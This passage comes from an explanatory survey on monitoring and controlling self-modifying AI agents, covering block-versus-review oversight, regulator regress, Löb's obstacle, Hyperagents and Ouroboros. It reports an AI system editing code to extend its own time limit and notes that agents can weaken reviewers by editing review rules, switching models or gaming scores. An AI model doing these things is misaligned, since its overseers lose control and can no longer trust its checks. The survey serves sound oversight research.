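where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The model scored 0.77 against the experts, and 0.79 on systems it had not seen before. Human annotators scored 0.88 with one another, but on only 15 traces. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model's labels were 94 per cent accurate. Together with a kappa of 0.77, this implies a chance agreement of about 74 per cent, probably because most types of failure are absent from most traces.

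Later studies have reused these categories without repeating the original count. *Ask Your Advisor* examined failed runs by agents that could consult a stronger model, and found that the main errors were ignoring another agent's input and verifying incorrectly. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators chose the main cause of each failure from four categories based on the original 14 types. Their agreement was lower, with a multi-annotator kappa of 0.62. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models could disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the same information and definitions.

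The categories also leave out many failures in real software. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63 per cent of the failures it collected from GitHub matched none of the original 14 types. Verification failures may therefore be a smaller share of failures in practice. Some of the 14 types also do not apply to every system. For example, the loss of conversation history does not arise when each agent holds its own context, according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026).

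Dong and colleagues adapted the categories to single agents that operate a computer. They classed 48 of 122 genuine failures (39.3 per cent) as verification or feedback problems, but in 36 of those 48 the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen didn't change. Ordinary code could catch many of these cases without a second model by looking for repeated actions on an unchanged screen.

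### Verdicts at the wrong time

A correct verdict can become wrong before the harness applies it. Suppose the regulator tests a proposal with version 12 of the instruction file, but the gate accepts another change before the test ends, creating version 13. An approval would then apply the proposal to a version it was never tested with. To prevent this, the harness can attach the version number to each verdict and require a new test if the file has changed.

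Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm. If the harness shuts down the invoicing agent after it cancels an invoice but before it issues the replacement, the customer has no valid invoice. The harness should either let the agent issue the replacement before stopping it or reverse the cancellation.

A time-limited control can end too soon. If foreign-currency refunds arrive once a month, a one-week trial of a new instruction will miss them about three times in four. An approval can also last too long. Carlucci and colleagues describe an engineer who withdraws a permission while the agent keeps using an access token issued earlier. The invoicing agent could likewise keep following a faulty instruction after a rollback if it loaded the instruction file at the start of its run, so the harness needs to restart any agent still using the faulty version.

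### Block first or review later?

A regulator can prevent harm by blocking each action until it reaches a verdict, but this makes the agent wait. If it reviews actions afterwards instead, the agent can work at full speed, but a bad action takes effect before anyone objects.

According to Carlucci and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring their internal agents after a session ends. Where the documents give a figure, a human sees a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. By then, engineers may have merged the agent's code into the company's software, and automated systems may have started using it. Some companies also immediately block certain actions by their most autonomous agents.

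The choice depends on how much harm a bad action does before the verdict and how much of it the company can undo. If the same regulator would reach the same verdicts either way, blocking is cheaper when

b < p × q × x,

where b is the cost of delaying one action, p is the chance that the action is bad, q is the share of bad actions that the regulator catches, and x is the cost of the harm done before the verdict plus the cost of undoing it. Bad actions that the regulator misses cause the same harm in both cases, so they don't affect the choice.

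Suppose one in ten of the invoicing agent's new instructions is bad, and the regulator catches 80 per cent of the bad ones after a 30-minute test. If each bad instruction would spoil 40 invoices in that time, at $20 each, x is $800 and blocking saves an average of $64 per proposal. The delay costs very little because the agent can keep working with its old instructions. This is usually true when agents change their own instructions, so those changes are a good place to block first.

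Blocking isn't worth the delay for edits to a draft program in a sandbox. If undoing a bad edit costs $1, blocking saves only 8 cents per edit at the same rates, and a 30-minute wait after every edit would cost far more. The regulator can review these edits in batches if the harness keeps the earlier versions.

The company can delay the effect of an irreversible action without making the agent wait. The agent keeps preparing invoices, and the harness holds them in a queue until the regulator has checked them. Customers then receive their invoices a little later.

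Any of these arrangements can fail if the producer works faster than the regulator. If the producer makes 12 proposals a day and the regulator can test only 10, the backlog grows by two a day. After 30 days, a new proposal waits six days for a verdict. If changes are blocked until the verdict, good ones arrive six days late. If they take effect before review, bad ones stay in force for those six days. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that a company slow the agent down or hold back its output whenever oversight can't keep up. In this example, that would mean limiting the producer to 10 proposals a day.

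## Who regulates the regulator?

A regulator can be wrong from the start or go out of date, as the invoicing company's refund test did when the records moved to a new table. Something has to detect and correct the error. If that job goes to a second regulator, that one can be wrong too and needs a third, and so on.

Adding layers of regulators also stops helping quite soon. If each regulator missed 10 per cent of bad changes and their errors were independent, two together would miss 1 per cent and three would miss 0.1 per cent. But if half of each regulator's misses came from a fault they all share, such as a wrong label in the test data, two would miss about 5.3 per cent and three about 5.0 per cent, and adding more could not bring the figure below 5 per cent.

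The chain therefore has to end somewhere. It could end with a protected core that never changes, mathematical proof, a regulator that improves under its own tests, or people.

### A protected core

The simplest answer is a protected core. EURISKO's developers kept a small body of code that its heuristics could not modify, and PROCTOR places its model judge under fixed checks that the judge cannot overrule. An engineer can read a short, fixed program from start to finish, which nobody can do with a language model. As long as the permissions hold, the agent can't alter the core, however many changes it proposes.

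Perrier (2026) argues on theoretical grounds in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that all self-modification is one part of a system acting on another, and that the part making the change must stay the same at least until the change is complete. This doesn't require a permanent core, because a different part could stay fixed each time.

The main objection to a core that never changes is that it also keeps its mistakes. If the company had locked the old refund test into the core, the harness would have kept rejecting correct work until an engineer changed the test. In that case the agent can't change the core but the engineer can, which makes the engineer the next regulator in the chain. It is also hard to decide how large the core should be. A small core can guarantee that every proposal goes through the tests, but not that the tests are any good. A larger core covers more, but more of it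 can go out of date.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) relies on proof instead. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. It also has a set of axioms, which are formal statements about its hardware, its own code, its environment and the reward it should maximise. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

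expected reward from switching now > expected reward from continuing to search.

When it finds both, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side matters because continuing to search might turn up a better rewrite. Suppose the machine would earn 100 if it never changed, and 110 with a certain rewrite. If the axioms imply that a little more searching would find a rewrite worth 120, the inequality is false for the first rewrite, so the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine makes is the best choice available, given its axioms. He also argued that the machine needs no higher-level checker, because the proof already covers everything the new program will do, including its own later rewrites.

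All of this depends on the axioms. If they wrongly state that refund records are in the old table, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful, and later proofs from the same axioms might not reveal the mistake. The machine also skips any useful rewrite whose value it cannot prove. Nobody can write adequate axioms for an agent built on a language model, because the axioms would have to describe how the model will respond to each new instruction. Perrier cites earlier work on building a real Gödel machine, which found that its designers would have to choose between an endless loop of evaluators and a single evaluator that they declare fixed.

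### The Löb obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent approves a successor much like itself, which approves another, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that an agent that relies on proof in the most straightforward way cannot do this, and may have to reject even an exact copy of itself.

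The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a system of axioms and rules strong enough for basic arithmetic, and let P be any statement. Anyone who uses T presumably believes that if T proves P, then P is true. Löb showed that T can prove this about P only if it can already prove P itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P".
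2. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then P". Logicians have a standard way of constructing sentences that refer to themselves like this.
3. If T proves L, then T can also prove that it does, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Putting the two together, T proves P.
4. T can carry out the reasoning in step 3, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
5. Combining this with the assumption in step 1, T proves "if T proves L, then P".
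6. That sentence is L. So T proves L and, by step 3, T proves P.

If T could vouch for its own proofs of every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

Suppose an agent acts only when T proves that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent can't list everything the successor will do, because the successor will meet situations the agent has not foreseen. It knows only that T will have proved each of the successor's actions safe. To approve the successor, it must infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can make that inference only for actions that T already proves safe, so it has no general reason to trust the successor.

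One workaround is to give each successor a weaker formal system. Let T₁ be a basic system T₀ with an added axiom that T₀ is reliable, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten successors the chain reaches T₀ and stops. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, but a self-improving agent needs successors that can prove more.

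Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid running out, but said these only partly resolved the underlying puzzle. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 that trusting successors too freely causes a different failure. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, at any time it likes. It reasons that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. The successor reasons the same way, and no version ever presses the button.

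*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Over time, the algorithm treats its own future estimates as reliable. This avoids Löb's theorem because the algorithm does not need a proof of its own reliability. But it is far too slow to use, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it does not choose actions.

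The obstacle matters less for present systems because their regulators rely on test results rather than proof. This avoids the limit set by Löb's theorem, but it means accepting that some bad changes will pass. Engineers can still prove narrower claims. For example, the invoicing company could prove that its harness never copies a proposal into place without a recorded pass. That proof is about one fixed program, so it doesn't require T to prove its own soundness, but it also doesn't show that the tests were reliable.

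### Making the improvement procedure editable

A core and a set of axioms both limit a system to what its designers thought of. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the procedure for generating changes can impose the same limit, because an agent improved by a fixed program can improve only in ways that the program's design allows. Adding another program to improve the first leaves the same problem, since the added program is also fixed. The paper therefore combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites code, in a single program. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including its own code.

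The system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, which used a fixed, hand-written step to decide what to improve. That step suited coding, because an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at rewriting itself. Getting better at writing poetry probably wouldn't help an agent rewrite itself.

The researchers also tried the system on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and on writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores from five runs on tasks the agents had not seen.

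| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent editable | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 is less impressive than it looks. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, and one later version got 49 per cent of decisions right while accepting nearly every paper. The lead over the hand-customised system could also be due to chance. The comparison with a fixed meta agent is stronger evidence, since the difference was statistically significant on both tasks.

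The improved meta agents also helped with a different task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues gave them 50 rounds to improve a grading agent, without letting them edit themselves further, and its median score rose from 0.0 to 0.630. The original meta agent achieved no gain in the same number of rounds. The improved ones had written a memory and a tool for tracking which changes had worked. But when the original could edit itself for 200 rounds, the grading agent reached 0.610, compared with 0.640 in a run that began with the improved ones. Past improvements seem to have sped up early progress more than they raised the score the system could eventually reach.

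All of this concerns the producer. The agents could not edit the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing which versions to build on. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed to make the runs safe and comparable and to prevent cheating. They also ran the agents' code in containers with limited resources and no general internet access, kept the test tasks hidden, and logged every change. They acknowledge that hiding the test tasks does not stop an agent from gaming its training score.

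In a separate experiment, the agents could rewrite the rule for choosing versions, which began as random choice. They averaged 0.491, compared with 0.428 when the choice stayed random and 0.532 under the researchers' own rule. These differences could be due to chance, so there is no sign yet that a system gains from controlling its own selection.

The grading task is more informative about regulators, because a grader is itself a judge. Starting from an existing grader, the system raised agreement with human experts from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent on the full benchmark. The new grader marked "almost correct" solutions as correct 70 times, down from 98. It also became stricter with correct solutions, recognising about 86 per cent of them instead of 92. So a regulator can improve under tests, at least modestly, but the tests here were human grades that the system could not edit. If it could have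 edited them, it could have reached 100 per cent agreement by changing them to match the grader's.

### An agent that can edit its review rules

Ouroboros, an open-source coding agent, keeps its review code in the same repository that it edits. According to *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026), each change to the agent's own code first goes through fixed checks. The harness then computes a fingerprint of the change (a short string that changes if the text does), sends the change to a panel of language models, and computes the fingerprint again before saving. If the fingerprints don't match, the harness cancels the change. If too few reviewers return a verdict, the change can't count as a clean pass.

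Whether the agent can edit its own review rules depends on a setting that the owner chooses:

| Mode | What the agent can change in its own repository |
|---|---|
| Light | Nothing |
| Advanced | Ordinary code, but not the protected files that govern it |
| Pro | Protected files too, if the change passes review |

In pro mode, the current reviewers can approve new rules for future reviewers. Under a written constitution, the agent cannot delete its core principles and must have its plan reviewed before it changes the bounds of review. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not list the protected files, so it is unclear how much of the review code advanced mode protects.

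When a regulator approves its own revisions, one mistake can make the next more likely. Suppose the reviewers accept 5 per cent of bad changes to the review rules, and each one they accept doubles that rate. The chance that at least one of 20 bad proposals passes is 64 per cent. If one does, the rate rises to 10 per cent, and the chance that another passes within the next 20 is 88 per cent. To catch this, engineers can test every new version of the regulator on a fixed set of planted faults. Out of 1,000 faults, the original would miss about 50 and the weakened version about 100. The test set must be part of a protected core that the agent cannot edit.

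An agent can also weaken its regulator without editing a rule. Razzhigaev and colleagues point out that an agent that chooses its own models could switch to a less restrained one through an ordinary settings change. They therefore treat a change of model as needing an audit trail.

The longest-running public copy of Ouroboros, called Hope, made 1,085 changes to itself in 161 days. Its reviewers recently blocked 63.5 per cent of attempted changes, so the review is more than a formality. But the figure does not show how many of the blocked changes were bad, or how many bad ones got through. The system's developers wrote the study, which follows a single deployment, and they accept that the reviewers may share the agent's blind spots. Ouroboros also scored well on several benchmarks, but the researchers switched self-modification off for those runs.

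Some controls stay outside the agent in every mode. A supervisor program starts and stops the agent, and handles the owner's emergency stop command before the agent can process it. The agent cannot raise its own spending limit with its ordinary tools. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no case in which the agent resisted a shutdown. These controls limit the damage from a bad change, but they don't check whether a change is good.

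### Must the judge be outside the system?

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that judgment has to sit structurally outside the system it governs. Some activities still work when directed at oneself, as when a self-driving car carries its passengers. Others don't. A football team can't referee its own match, and a driver can't issue his own licence. Sawaf puts governance in this second group because the authority to judge can't come from the party being judged. Sawaf argues that self-governing professions are not a counterexample, because in practice they give the power to judge to people outside the governed body and work under external oversight.

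He mainly criticizes AI companies that oversee their own models. Their internal teams can see inside the system but aren't independent, while government regulators are independent but rely on the companies for access. He proposes a judgment layer that connects to the system while it runs but stays outside it, and whose decisions can be inspected.

By this standard, the reviewers in Ouroboros's pro mode are not outside the agent, because the agent can propose changes to their rules. The supervisor is outside the agent but does not judge quality. The agent in *Hyperagents* cannot change its evaluator, although the same researchers are responsible for both.

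Sawaf's argument is partly about what the word "governance" means, which can't settle how well a system checks itself. In Sion and April's experiment, the builder's own tests caught most of the planted faults. Sawaf is more persuasive about authority. A self-check may find many faults, but if the agent can change or overrule it, it can't protect anyone when the agent and the check conflict. An outside judge can also be wrong, so moving the judge outside doesn't end the regress. If others can inspect the judge's decisions, the same problem applies to them.

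A system that edits its judge may also lose track of what the judge approved. Perrier represents an update as an operation U, and the process of telling one state of the system from another as an operation D. The expression

[U, D] = UD − DU

is zero when the order of the two makes no difference, which is the case when updates leave the judging apparatus alone. If the system's description of itself, R, is built from D, then [U, R] is a sum of terms that each contain [U, D]. Unless those terms cancel, an update that alters the judging also alters the self-description.

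Suppose the invoicing company calls a version of its agent "approved" if it passes 50 protected cases. If an update replaces some of those cases, the agent may keep describing itself as approved even though the word now means passing a different set. Perrier notes that ordinary software avoids this problem through records kept outside the software, such as version histories. The harness's record of each decision serves the same purpose because it includes the version of the tests. The paper presents a mathematical model and no experiments, so it shows how the confusion could arise but not how often it would cause harm.

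### People as the last regulator

People can repair a protected core, correct an axiom or relabel a test, and they decide what counts as acceptable work. But Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that adding a person does not by itself produce oversight. The person must know what the system can do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time.

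Their evidence comes mainly from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

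Such audits take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, reading the log would take about half an hour. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

Watching the agent as it works adds time pressure. One scientist checked an analysis of walking flies with a simple graph of left and right leg movements. The legs should move in opposition, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. The check is efficient because it picks out one meaningful sign from a mass of data, but it can miss errors. Some programming languages number items from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video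 frame while the graph still looks plausible.

People can also steer an agent in advance by giving it instructions and limits. If they say too little, the agent may choose a bad method, but if they spell out every step, they do much of the work themselves. Limits also need to be protected from the agent. When experiments by Sakana AI's "AI Scientist" ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

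The study describes these difficulties in detail, but it doesn't show how common they are, since most of its evidence comes from one laboratory. Better agents may not make oversight easier, because people tend to stop paying attention to a system that is nearly always right and then miss its rare failures. Passi and Singh warn that the people nominally in charge can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had no real means of preventing. Passi and Singh want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility by making the agents' work easier to inspect and deciding in advance who can halt an agent or withdraw its access. The people overseeing agents also need enough time and expertise.

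The invoicing company could keep the workload manageable by having people review changes to the regulator instead of every task log. If its agent handles 100 tasks a day and each log takes half an hour to read, reading them all would take 50 hours a day. If the regulator's tests and rules change twice a week, spending two hours on each change would take an engineer only four hours a week. The regulator would still review the agent's own proposals. But this works only if the harness sends every change in those tests and rules to a person, so the code that does this has to be in the protected core.
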